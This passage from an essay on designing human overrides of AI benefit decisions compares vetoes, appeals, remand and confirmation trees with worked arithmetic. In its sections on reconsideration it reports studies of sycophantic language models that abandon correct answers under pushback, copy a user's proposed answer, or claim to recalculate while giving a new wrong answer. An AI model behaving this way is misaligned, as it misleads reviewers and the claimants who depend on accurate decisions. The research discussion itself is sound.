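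She may also never see the answer she wants, however often she blocks the system's. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when it had a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Park argues that better prompts can't get round a limit the vendor has set, so a veto over a system like this needs a way to pass the case to somebody who can decide it.

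Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their economic model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows little about the options, she approves his proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives him real authority. This depends on the two wanting reasonably similar things and on some of the alternatives being bad enough to make guessing dangerous.

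The boss might still do better to give up her formal authority. If she can't overrule him, the subordinate has more reason to investigate, and his extra effort may be worth more to her than the control she loses. Suppose she learns about the options with probability E and he does with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving aside what it costs to learn, her expected payoffs are

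if she can overrule him: EB + (1 − E)eαB

if she can't: eαB + (1 − e)EB

The boss's expected payoff is eE(1 − α)B higher when she keeps authority than when she gives it up. Aghion and Tirole argue for giving up authority because this raises e. An AI system's e stays the same whoever has the last word, so keeping authority can't leave the boss worse off, and she should keep her right to overrule the system.

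That result is too favorable to the reviewer, because in the model a boss who has informed herself is never mistaken. The bail judges also believed they knew something useful, but most of them did worse than the algorithm. The agency should keep the formal right to overrule, but let each caseworker use it only on the kinds of case where a trial has shown that her overrides help.

Formal authority also achieves little if software has already filtered what the reviewer sees. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. A caseworker who has full power to substitute her own answer but only four minutes for each file has very little real authority.

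### Overrides in one direction

Under the break-even rule, an agency should sometimes make overrides one-way, letting a caseworker overturn refusals but not approvals. For example, suppose that 60 of the hundred claims should be approved and 40 refused. As before, the system gets 90% of each kind right, the caseworker gets 70%, and their errors are independent. The system then makes 42 refusals, 6 of them wrong, and 58 approvals, 4 of them wrong. A wrongful refusal again counts five times as much as a wrongful payment, and the caseworker overrides the system whenever she disagrees and is allowed to.

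| The caseworker may overturn | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Refusals only | 1.8 | 14.8 | 23.8 |
| Approvals only | 22.2 | 1.2 | 112.2 |
| Both | 18 | 12 | 102 |

Letting the reviewer overturn refusals cuts the total harm from errors by 30%, even though accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. Letting her overturn both refusals and approvals triples the harm. She is equally skilled at reviewing both, but when she wrongly overturns an approval, a family that qualifies for help loses it.

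The gain depends on the reviewer identifying wrong refusals, not just on paying more people. Six of every seven refusals are right, so overturning refusals at random would cost more than it saved. The example assumes she catches 70% of the wrong ones. If she catches fewer than 36%, her overrides of refusals cost more than they save. That could happen if she tends to misjudge the same claims as the system.

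*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives a general condition for when an agency should hand a case to a reviewer. The agency sees the algorithm's verdict and then either acts on it or lets the reviewer decide. The reviewer has private information but may have different goals. Xu proves that handing over the case helps only if the reviewer's information could lead her to either decision and the agency would agree with her each time if it knew what she knew. The agency applies this test separately to each verdict, so it may well hand over refusals and keep approvals.

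For the hundred claims, the caseworker's opinion should affect the decision only when the system refuses a claim. A wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the agency should pay any claim with more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of being deserving. After the system refuses a claim, that chance is 14%. It rises to 28% if the caseworker thinks the claim is good and falls to 7% if she doesn't, so the agency should pay only if she thinks it is good. After the system approves a claim, the chance is 93%, and it is still 85% if she objects. The agency should pay either way, so it has no reason to ask her.

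The reviewer's own preferences matter too. If she approves a claim only when she is more than half sure of it, she will never use her power to overturn a refusal. Xu assumes the agency already knows how much information the reviewer has and what she wants. A real agency would have to run a trial to find out.

Xu also describes something close to a one-way override in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. The county automatically takes up any report above a certain score. A social worker sees the scores of the other reports and decides whether to take them up, so he can add cases but can't drop the ones the algorithm rates most serious.

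This approach won't work where supply is fixed. If a reviewer moves one patient up the kidney waiting list, another moves down, so every approval is also a refusal for someone else. The agency would have to count the harm to the displaced patient, whom the reviewer may know nothing about.

### Review of every case or only on appeal

Reviewing every case takes a lot of staff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. An agency likewise needs to know how many files one reviewer can handle. Cohen and colleagues, several of them at the business school INSEAD, propose avoiding most of the reviewing by letting the AI decide first and bringing in a person only when somebody appeals.

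They argue that this saves scarce expertise and gives people a say. An appeal can also bring out facts that the system lacks. For example, a kidney allocation algorithm may sensibly factor in distance, but a reviewer might see that Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a patient there needs different treatment. Psychologists call such facts broken-leg cues, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg. Statistical models tend to leave such facts out because they are rare.

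Appeals also produce a one-way override without a special rule, because people appeal against refusals and hardly ever against approvals. If claimants have some idea whether the system got their case wrong, appeals will also select the cases most worth reading. Suppose that half of the 6 wrongly refused claimants appeal, but only one in six of the 36 rightly refused claimants do. The caseworker then reads 9 files instead of 42. Her precision rises from 28% to 54%, and the total cost is 25.3, only slightly more than if she had reviewed every refusal.

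But if people who were wrongly refused are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, the reviewer reads 7 files and the total cost is 32.3, only slightly less than the 34 with no review.

The people with the best cases may well be the ones who don't appeal. Some don't know they can, some can't tell that anything went wrong, and a family about to lose its home may have no time to fill in forms. Cohen and colleagues recognise that well-resourced people may make most appeals, and that poorer people may find it harder to challenge a decision that seems authoritative. They suggest providing free appeal assistants, like public defenders, or even paying people who win. They also discuss fees and penalties to discourage weak appeals, but a fee could also deter a poor claimant with a good case.

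In some cases the person harmed can't appeal. For example, a child whose maltreatment report Allegheny County wrongly drops can't challenge the score. Appeals won't reveal wrongful payments either. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore also investigate a random sample of unchallenged decisions and review every case where the person at risk has no practical way to object.

There isn't much evidence on how well this works, and Cohen and colleagues say that little research compares ways of putting people into the process. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster by Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, reports two online studies of an imaginary loan application. Three of them also worked on the appeal proposal. In the first study, the 295 participants tended to prefer a human check before the algorithm's decision reached them. In the second, with 974 participants, telling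 some of them that a human check might also turn a good outcome into a bad one moved preferences towards review on appeal. The effect depended on whether a person or an algorithm made the first decision, but that interaction was small, explaining about 2% of the variation. Both studies measured what people said they would prefer, so they can't show whether appeals catch more mistakes or who would use them.

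### What takes effect while the case is open

After the caseworker rejects a refusal, settling the case may take days or weeks, perhaps because the agency sends it back to the system. In the meantime, the agency can suspend the refusal or leave it in effect.

Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop him later at some loss. She steps in only if the benefit of stopping him exceeds that loss, and lets smaller mistakes go. This suits an automated system that makes thousands of minor decisions, as long as people can actually undo them. It fails for irreversible actions, because the reviewer can step in only after the action is taken. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that checks before irreversible steps can reduce the risk.

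For everything in between, the agency can compare the harm on each side. Let p be the chance that the rejected decision is wrong, H the harm if a wrong decision runs until the matter is settled, and D the harm from holding up a right one. The agency should suspend the decision if

pH > (1 − p)D.

This has the same form as the break-even rule for overrides, but H and D count only the harm done during the wait.

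Suppose the system stops a family's housing payments of £120 a week, a caseworker objects, and the dispute takes four weeks to settle. If the agency keeps paying and the system was right, it loses up to £480. If it stops paying and the system was wrong, it can repay the £480 later but can't restore a tenancy the family has lost. A one-in-ten chance of an eviction that the agency values at £20,000 makes H at least £2,000, about four times D. At the caseworker's 28% precision on refusals, continuing to pay is justified if H is more than about 2.6 times D, so the payments should continue. If a colleague could settle the dispute in two days, the risk of eviction would be close to zero and the agency could let the refusal take effect in the meantime.

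The agency needs to define "suspended". If the system has refused a new claim, suspending the refusal changes nothing for a claimant who wasn't already receiving payments. The agency has to decide whether she gets a provisional award, perhaps a partial one, and whether she must repay it if she loses. It should also set a time limit, since whoever benefits from the interim arrangement has a reason to delay the final decision.

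Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suspending a kidney allocation for a day may waste the organ, so the agency must either finish its checks before the kidney arrives or let the system's choice stand and use any objection to improve the next choice.

Sometimes an objection reveals a defect that affects thousands of decisions, such as an out-of-date income limit. Sales thinks that, for similar defects, courts may need to devise orders that do justice to the individual without scrapping an expensive and generally effective system, and that give the authority time to fix it. While it corrects the limit, an agency can similarly suspend only the decisions in which the old limit changed the result and leave the rest in force.

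| Condition | Suitable form of override |
|---|---|
| The reviewer is less accurate on the same evidence and has no extra facts | No review on the merits; she may object only on grounds that a colleague can check |
| A trial shows that her private information improves decisions in some types of case | Review on the merits, in those types only |
| She can spot a wrong amount but can't work out the right one | A veto, with a default that she would be willing to use |
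| Blocking a decision would leave the person worse off than a wrong decision would | Substitution by somebody qualified to make the decision |
| One kind of mistake is much worse, and her precision is high enough in one direction only | A one-way override |
| The supply is fixed, so helping one person harms another | No one-way override; count the harm to both people |
| People can recognise a wrong decision and have help to challenge it | Review on appeal, plus checks on a random sample of unchallenged decisions |
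| The person at risk can't appeal | Review of every such case |
| A wrong decision would do lasting harm and waiting is cheap | Suspend the decision until the matter is settled |
| Waiting would do lasting harm | Check in advance, or let the decision run |
| The decision is minor and easy to undo | Let it run, and stop it later if the harm justifies the cost |

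## Sending a rejected decision back to the system for reconsideration

A veto leaves a default in force, but somebody still has to decide the claim. Sending the decision back for reconsideration suits a caseworker who can see that an award is wrong but can't work out the right one, because she only has to report the problem and the system does the calculation. The system can also weigh information that only she had along with everything else in the file.

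### How the exchange works

The caseworker starts by stating an objection that identifies a specific fact and gives evidence a colleague can check, such as "The £3,100 recorded in March was arrears for an earlier year, as the employer's letter shows." "This family deserves help" doesn't give the system any fact to re-examine. She should also say what would change if she is right, because some valid objections make no difference to the result. In a panel discussion printed in Pierce, Elliott and colleagues (1989), *Administrative Law Symposium*, the law professor Peter Strauss complained that a court had once sent back a complex car-safety rule because of a problem with a crash-test dummy's neck.

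The agency then has to put the objection into a form the system can use. A fixed scoring formula gives the same score for the same inputs, so sending a claim back achieves nothing unless somebody corrects or adds an input. A language model can read the objection along with the file and the letter. The agency has to choose whether to also give the model its earlier decision, its earlier reasons and the caseworker's preferred answer, since any of these can sway the result.

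The agency can have the same model decide again or use a different one. Either way, the new decision should come with reasons that address the objection. For the arrears, that means recalculating the family's income without the £3,100 or explaining why the money still counts, rather than just restating the income rule.

The agency needs to limit how many times a caseworker can send a claim back and settle who ends the process. If she could keep sending it back until the system granted it, she would in effect be making the decision herself. A sensible rule is to let her send a claim back once, and again only if she has found new evidence. The system's latest decision then stands, unless the agency lets her refer the claim to another person.

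### What happens when courts send decisions back

US courts use a similar procedure, called remand. When a court finds a fault in a federal agency's decision, it usually sends the case back for the agency to decide again. The rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. It covers questions of fact, the application of law to facts and even some questions of law, according to *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2019).

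In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) checked whether agencies do what the court wanted after a remand, as lawyers tend to assume. Their main result, which Elliott reported at the 1989 panel, was that agencies made a major change after about 35–40% of remands, more than he had expected. He credited the "second look" itself rather than how hard the court had looked. He and Schuck had searched for other explanations for the changes and found none.

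Later counts are higher. Walker and Saywell traced 213 immigration cases that courts had sent back. The applicant won at least some relief in 50.7% of them and lost in 20.7%. The rest were hard to classify, often because the government had closed the case. In patent disputes, over 50% of remands reversed some aspect of the original ruling, according to *PTAB Remand Not Always Deja Vu*, a post on the patent-law blog Patents Post-Grant.

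So experts do fairly often change their decisions after a less expert reviewer objects, but these figures are a poor guide to what software would do. Nobody knows how many of the original decisions were wrong, so the counts don't show how many reversals were correct. Courts send back only decisions they have found fault with, which are presumably worse than average. The immigration cases also took 2.2 years on average, long enough for people's circumstances to change. And an agency that ignores a court may lose again. The government's immigration appeals board discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80% of its new decisions, but no comparable pressure makes a benefits system address an objection.

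Elliott also suspected that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would respond more seriously to its scientific advisers than to judges, because scientists could find the errors in the agency's maths. This was a hypothesis for a study he hoped to do. If he was right, a reviewer who knows less than the system will need to point to a specific problem to get the system to seriously reconsider its decision.

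Remand can also help people who never went to court. Fewer than 2% of immigration decisions reach a court, and Walker and Saywell argue that sending a case back gives the agency a chance to fix the same fault elsewhere. A benefits agency can get the same benefit by passing objections to the people who maintain the system. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a similar plan by Nevada's employment department for unemployment appeals. An AI tool would draft each ruling. A referee who disagreed would revise the draft herself, which is substitution, but the department would also investigate the discrepancy.

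### True and false reversals

Whether reconsideration helps depends mainly on two rates. The true reversal rate is the share of wrong decisions that the system changes when somebody challenges them. The false reversal rate is the share of right decisions that it changes.

The reviewer of the hundred claims rejects 34 of the system's decisions, of which 7 are wrong and 27 are right. Suppose the system, on reconsideration, reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. It then corrects 4.2 errors and introduces 2.7 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If it instead reverses 30% of the right decisions, it introduces 8.1 errors and accuracy falls to 86.1%. That is much better than the 70% she would get by substituting her own answers, but worse than the 90% the system achieves with no reviewer.

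Write t for the true reversal rate and f for the false one. Reconsideration raises accuracy if 7t is greater than 27f, which means that the false rate must be below about 26% of the true rate. More generally, if p is the share of her rejections that are right and r is the relative cost of the two mistakes, as in the break-even rule for overrides, reconsideration beats having no reviewer if

f/t < r × p/(1 − p).

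A reviewer who is good at spotting errors can work with a system that readily reverses its decisions when she rejects them. Suppose 60% of her rejections are right, and reversing a correct decision is as bad as keeping a wrong one. Sending decisions back then does no net harm as long as the system's reversal rate for correct decisions is at most 1.5 times its rate for wrong ones.

If her overrides would already do more good than harm, the agency should also compare reconsideration with substitution. In the earlier example of one-way overrides, a wrongful refusal was five times as bad as a wrongful payment, and letting the caseworker overturn refusals cut the total harm from 34 to 23.8. Sending those refusals back would cut it to 22.5 at rates of 60% and 10%. At rates of 60% and 30%, the total would be 24.6, and the agency would do better to let her overturn the refusals herself.

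The same arithmetic supports limiting the number of rounds. Suppose the rates are 60% and 10% in every round and she resubmits every claim the system hasn't changed. Accuracy is 91.5% after one round, 90.8% after two, 89.2% after three and 85.9% after five. The system makes most of its corrections in the first round, while each further round spoils additional good decisions.

In practice the rates probably change from round to round, and they may get worse. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 paper on responses to disagreement, cites two 2025 studies in which models changed their positions and became less accurate as users kept pressing them.

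### Systems that give way

Language models often agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

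All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may be changed to another wrong answer.

The wording of the challenge strongly affected accuracy. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Neither question gives a reason to think the answer is wrong, so a caseworker's tone could affect the reconsidered decision more than the merits of her objection do.

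These models are now out of date, and the experiment cut their replies off at 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows how much such a limit matters. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, when it had 96 tokens, and 43% when it had 1,024. The share of right answers it dropped also rose, but only from 8% to 14%.

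Lee derives a break-even rule equivalent to the one above, but for challenging every answer instead of only those a reviewer rejects. About a third of Qwen3-4B's MMLU answers were initially wrong, so challenging every answer with the longer limit raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Only about a fifth of the caseworker's rejections are justified, so the same reversal rates would do slight harm. The last column of this table applies Lee's rates to the caseworker's 34 rejections.

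| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | True reversal rate | False reversal rate | Accuracy on the hundred claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 89.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science questions | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | 92.5% |

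Only the last row exceeds the 90% that the system achieves alone. This shows that a published finding that challenges improve a model may not carry over to a reviewer whose objections are usually wrong. The figures are not a forecast, because Lee's challenges contained no information and a good objection does.

Larger, more recent models vary widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They replayed each conversation twice, once with a line of pushback and once without it, and counted only the difference, because a model may change its answer when asked again even if nobody objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the harder arithmetic problems.

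On moral questions, the models that gave way most to a user with the opposite opinion differed from those that gave way most to a user who only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user raised a hedged doubt. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case. A single sycophancy score from a vendor is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to an agency's objections.

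Because the moral questions had no agreed right answers, Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much as an agency would want. Without pushback, 15% of its replies contained visible calculations. Under most of the civil challenges, 70% to 91% did, and at least 85% of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude dropped wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

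Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones under the same pressure. In one case, it correctly worked through a 54-step problem. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it gave a new, wrong answer without showing any calculation. A caseworker who received that reply might well think she had caught a mistake.

### Systems that repeat themselves

A system can also return the same decision with better-sounding reasons. An audience member at the 1989 panel raised the same problem about court review of agencies. Close scrutiny is supposed to make an agency analyse a problem before it reaches a conclusion, but the agency might instead produce more careful analysis to support a conclusion it has already reached. Cass Sunstein, who was also on the panel, replied that people who have to analyse a problem often start to think about it differently. He gave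 the example of the Reagan administration, which tried to scrap a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints, lost in court, and then reconsidered.

In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs when it decided to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) recounts that the EPA reissued the rule early the next year, using cost data already in the record that it had compiled after deciding to regulate. The rule may have been justified all along, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether anyone seriously considered dropping it.

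The system can be right to repeat a rejected decision, and it should repeat 27 of the 34 that the caseworker rejects. It is hard to identify the other 7, and the system's reasons may not help much. Pasquale worries that generative AI makes plausible justifications so easy to produce that officials will simply sign them. An objection could make this worse, because the model can tailor its next justification to answer it.

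Models also seem to favour their first answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared models' confidence with and without a memory of their first answers. Models with that memory were more confident in their first answer and less likely to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in favour of it. A model that changes its answer too rarely when nobody objects can therefore still change it too readily when a reviewer disagrees.

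A written argument can make an error harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 full derivations for some arithmetic problems, presented as the model's own earlier work. Correct derivations effectively kept the model from dropping right answers when a user disputed them. But derivations with one corrupted step also made it 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to drop a wrong answer than if it had seen only the answer.

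Even so, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 57% of the corrupted derivations under one wording of the dispute and 38% under another, and abandoned only 6% and 4% of the correct ones. Both times, it abandoned correct derivations at about a tenth of the rate at which it corrected corrupted ones, well within the caseworker's limit of 26%. The model could check these problems by redoing the sum, and on a fresh set it was less clear that having a correct derivation helped the model keep its answer. An agency shouldn't expect the same results when the system judges whether somebody's hardship is genuine.

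### Getting a better second decision

The material sent back to the system should usually leave out the caseworker's preferred answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user proposes, using short factual questions and mostly small open models. Stating the right answer corrected many errors, but stating a plausible wrong answer also made the models drop many right ones. Some of the models usually copied the user's answer word for word. A system that does this returns the caseworker's own judgement with the system's authority attached, without reconsidering the claim, and she is right on only 70 of the hundred claims.

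A preference is harder to hide on a yes-or-no claim, since anyone who objects to a refusal presumably wants a grant. The agency can avoid revealing it by starting a fresh run that contains the file and the new evidence but no sign that anybody objected. The fresh run should also leave out the earlier decision and its reasons, because both can anchor a model. After the new decision, somebody can check separately whether it addresses the objection.

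Rerunning a system corrects few errors if nothing else changes. Tran tested 81 questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Starting a new chat corrected none of them, and asking again in the same chat corrected two. Adding a single retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76%. A retrieved sentence without the answer corrected at most 16% of the persistent errors across four models, and in the worst case it made a model abandon 70% of its correct answers.

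This is the best support for requiring new evidence with an objection, and it suggests that the evidence must directly address the disputed point. A letter giving the dates of the arrears would qualify, but a general leaflet about arrears would not and might do harm. Somebody should also check that the letter is genuine, because a system that responds well to evidence will also respond to false evidence.

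Tran's results seem to conflict with Lee's, where a bare challenge led a model to correct 43% of its errors. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A model can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question if it has space to reason, but reasoning won't give it a fact it lacks. If the caseworker thinks the system added up the income wrongly, a fresh run with room for a full calculation may be enough, but if she thinks it lacks a fact, she has to supply one.

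The wording of the request can also affect the decision. Huang and Zhang found that when they asked for a yes-or-no answer, pressure often shifted models towards "no", even when they reversed the question. The system could therefore overturn a refusal when asked "Should this refusal stand?" but uphold it when asked "Should we grant this claim?" It's safer to ask for a complete new decision with its calculation.

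Using a different model avoids some of these problems, because it has not already given an answer and may not make the same mistakes. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. Tran's fresh chats show that a model can repeat its errors after a restart, but they don't show that another model would correct them. Suppose the second model is also right 90% of the time, decides each rejected claim without seeing either earlier answer, and errs independently of the first model and the caseworker. Accuracy on the hundred claims would then rise to 93.6%. If the two models share half their errors, accuracy would be about 92%. But a second model that is right less than 79% of the time would lower accuracy, even if its errors were independent.

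Telling the system to stand firm is less promising. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, with no measurable effect. Adjusting the model's internal activity stopped it from dropping right answers, but also stopped nearly all corrections of wrong ones. Instructions can work better on larger models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often in another way, which *FIGS* links to paternalism. Those tests used conversations, where tone matters more than in a benefits claim. Still, an agency that makes its system firmer should check that it hasn't just made it ignore objections.

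To find out how reliably the system reconsiders, the agency has to challenge decisions whose correct result it already knows. It can then measure how often the system reverses right decisions (the false reversal rate) and wrong ones (the true reversal rate). It needs both rates, since a system that never reverses anything has a false reversal rate of zero. The objections should resemble what caseworkers write, because the wording matters so much, and some should be persuasive but false. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a method the agency could adapt, in which a language model invents a justification, and even a fake citation, for a wrong answer when the original was right and for the right answer when the original was wrong.

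The agency should also run each test case again with no objection, as Huang and Zhang did, to see how often the decision changes anyway. If ten runs of the same claim split six to four without an objection, a reversal after an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it.

These tests need a fair number of cases. With a true reversal rate of 60%, reconsideration does more good than harm across the hundred claims only if the false reversal rate is below about 15.6%. If the system reverses 10 of 100 right decisions under challenge, the 95% confidence interval for the false rate runs from roughly 5% to 18%, so reconsideration might still do harm. If it reverses 30 of 300, the interval is about 7% to 14%, and the agency can be reasonably confident that the false rate is low enough, if the estimate of the true rate is sound. The agency should repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates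 the model, because both rates may have changed.

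## Requiring a second judgement before an override takes effect

Under reject-then-confirm, somebody else checks the caseworker's objection before it takes effect. This differs from sending a decision back, where the agency has the system check its own work.

Suppose a colleague who is also right 70% of the time reads the 34 claims on which the caseworker rejected the system's decision, without knowing what she or the system decided. He agrees with her on 4.9 of the system's 7 errors, but also on 8.1 of its 27 good decisions. Final accuracy is 86.8%, far better than the 70% she would get by overriding alone but below the 90% that the system achieves with no reviewer.

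Confirmation raises override precision from 21% to 38%, so overrides reduce total harm if r is above 1.7, rather than 3.9. In the earlier example where the caseworker could overturn only refusals and r was 5, confirmation would cut the total harm from 23.8 to 22.5 but require 15 extra readings.

For some biometric identification, the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm the system's match before anyone acts on it. This rule applies to accepting the system's output rather than overriding it.

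### The hybrid confirmation tree

Researchers have studied nearly the same procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer is therefore overruled only when both people disagree with it.

Write h for the accuracy of each person and m for the accuracy of the machine. If all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

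hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where the machine is wrong and both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the tie-breaker agrees with the machine. With h at 70% and m at 90%, the terms are 63%, 4.9% and 18.9%, which add up to the 86.8% above.

Some algebra shows when the tree beats the machine alone:

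(h/(1 − h))² > m/(1 − m).

If the machine is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. That threshold rises to 81% if the machine is right 95% of the time, and to 91% if it is right 99% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten datasets. Four came from medicine (two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies), three from online reviews, and the others from deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. They contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3. The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from 20% (expert colonoscopists) to 49% (fake hotel reviews).

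The researchers simulated the use of the tree. They took judgements that people in those datasets had made without AI help, paired them in every possible way and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was contested, and might take more care over it or guess which answer came from the machine.

For an agency whose system is better than its staff, comparing the tree with the AI alone matters more than comparing it with AI advice. Tie-breakers backed the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected it 47% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The tree lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by overturning correct AI answers (29% of 21) and gained about 6 by correcting wrong ones (47% of 13), so it was roughly as accurate as the AI alone,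 although these figures are rounded.

In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six datasets and found that the tree "consistently underperformed compared to the machine alone". It beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. The tree is therefore a good way to organise human decisions if the law or the public requires them, but adding it to a system that outperforms the reviewers will usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

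The fake hotel reviews show how bad this can get. People were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When the two disagreed, the AI was right about 87% of the time, but the tree gave the decision to somebody who was right only about half the time. The formula gives an accuracy of about 70%. The tree still did better than people who had the AI's advice, because those people ignored so much of it. It was 6 points less accurate than another group, who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of how accurate it was.

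The companion paper also points out that an agency can adjust which mistakes the tree makes by retuning the machine. If the machine approved every benefits claim, both people would have to say no before the agency refused one. If it refused every claim, both would have to say yes before the agency paid. With settings in between, the agency can trade wrongful refusals against wrongful payments more gradually, which it can't easily do with a vote among people.

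The tree differs from the usual form of reject-then-confirm because its first reviewer judges blind, whereas a caseworker normally sees the system's refusal before she objects to it. Seeing the refusal first may help. If she stuck to her own view as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did, and a colleague then judged her objections independently, accuracy would be 88.6%, compared with 86.8% for the tree, and the colleague would read 23 files instead of 34. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with advice alone and did not test this combination, so it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

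### Choosing who confirms

A colleague of equal ability is the simplest choice, but not a very good one in this example. A confirmer whose errors are independent, whether a person or a second AI model, has to be right more than 79% of the time to improve on the system. The confirmer can be less accurate than the system because the caseworker has already picked out claims on which the system is wrong more often.

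A more expert colleague might reach that level. If he is right 85% of the time, final accuracy is 91.9%. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, but with one from the bottom third it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. Experts are expensive, but they would read only the contested cases, about a third of the total.

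*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study in which two or three senior readers with at least five years' experience made the decision when radiologists had cleared a woman but the AI recommended calling her back for more tests. The radiologists who first read the images could not see the AI's result. In GEMINI, the review followed a human decision that conflicted with the AI's recommendation, but a benefits agency could divide the work in the same way for overrides.

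A supervisor has the authority to make the result final but may be no more skilled at the task than the reviewer. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI's riskiest cases went to a meeting of two readers and a programme director. A supervisor may also care about targets or budgets. A manager who wants to stop overrides, as some in Poland's employment service did, could withhold confirmation without announcing a ban. The agency should record how often each supervisor confirms overrides and check a sample of the refusals.

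A small office with nobody else to ask could have the same caseworker review the case again a week later. This can catch a slip such as a misread date, but she will repeat many of her mistakes because she knows no more than she did. If she repeats her earlier view half the time and judges afresh the other half, accuracy would be 78.4%. If she repeats it 80% of the time, accuracy would be 73.4%, barely above what she would get with no second look.

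The person confirming an override needs to see the caseworker's evidence. If the claimant told her about a hardship that the file doesn't mention, a colleague who reads only the file will probably side with the system. He should see her note of the facts but not her conclusion.

Asking the colleague a narrower question also helps. In the earlier example, 8 of the caseworker's 34 objections rested on a fact the system never had, and she was right on 5 of them. A colleague can judge whether the employer's letter is genuine and whether it changes the income calculation more reliably than he can judge the whole claim. If he is right on 90% of these 8, he confirms on average 4.5 good objections and 0.3 bad ones, and accuracy reaches 94.2%. That is higher than if he reread all 34 claims, and he reads less than a quarter as many.

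### How many rejections should outweigh the system

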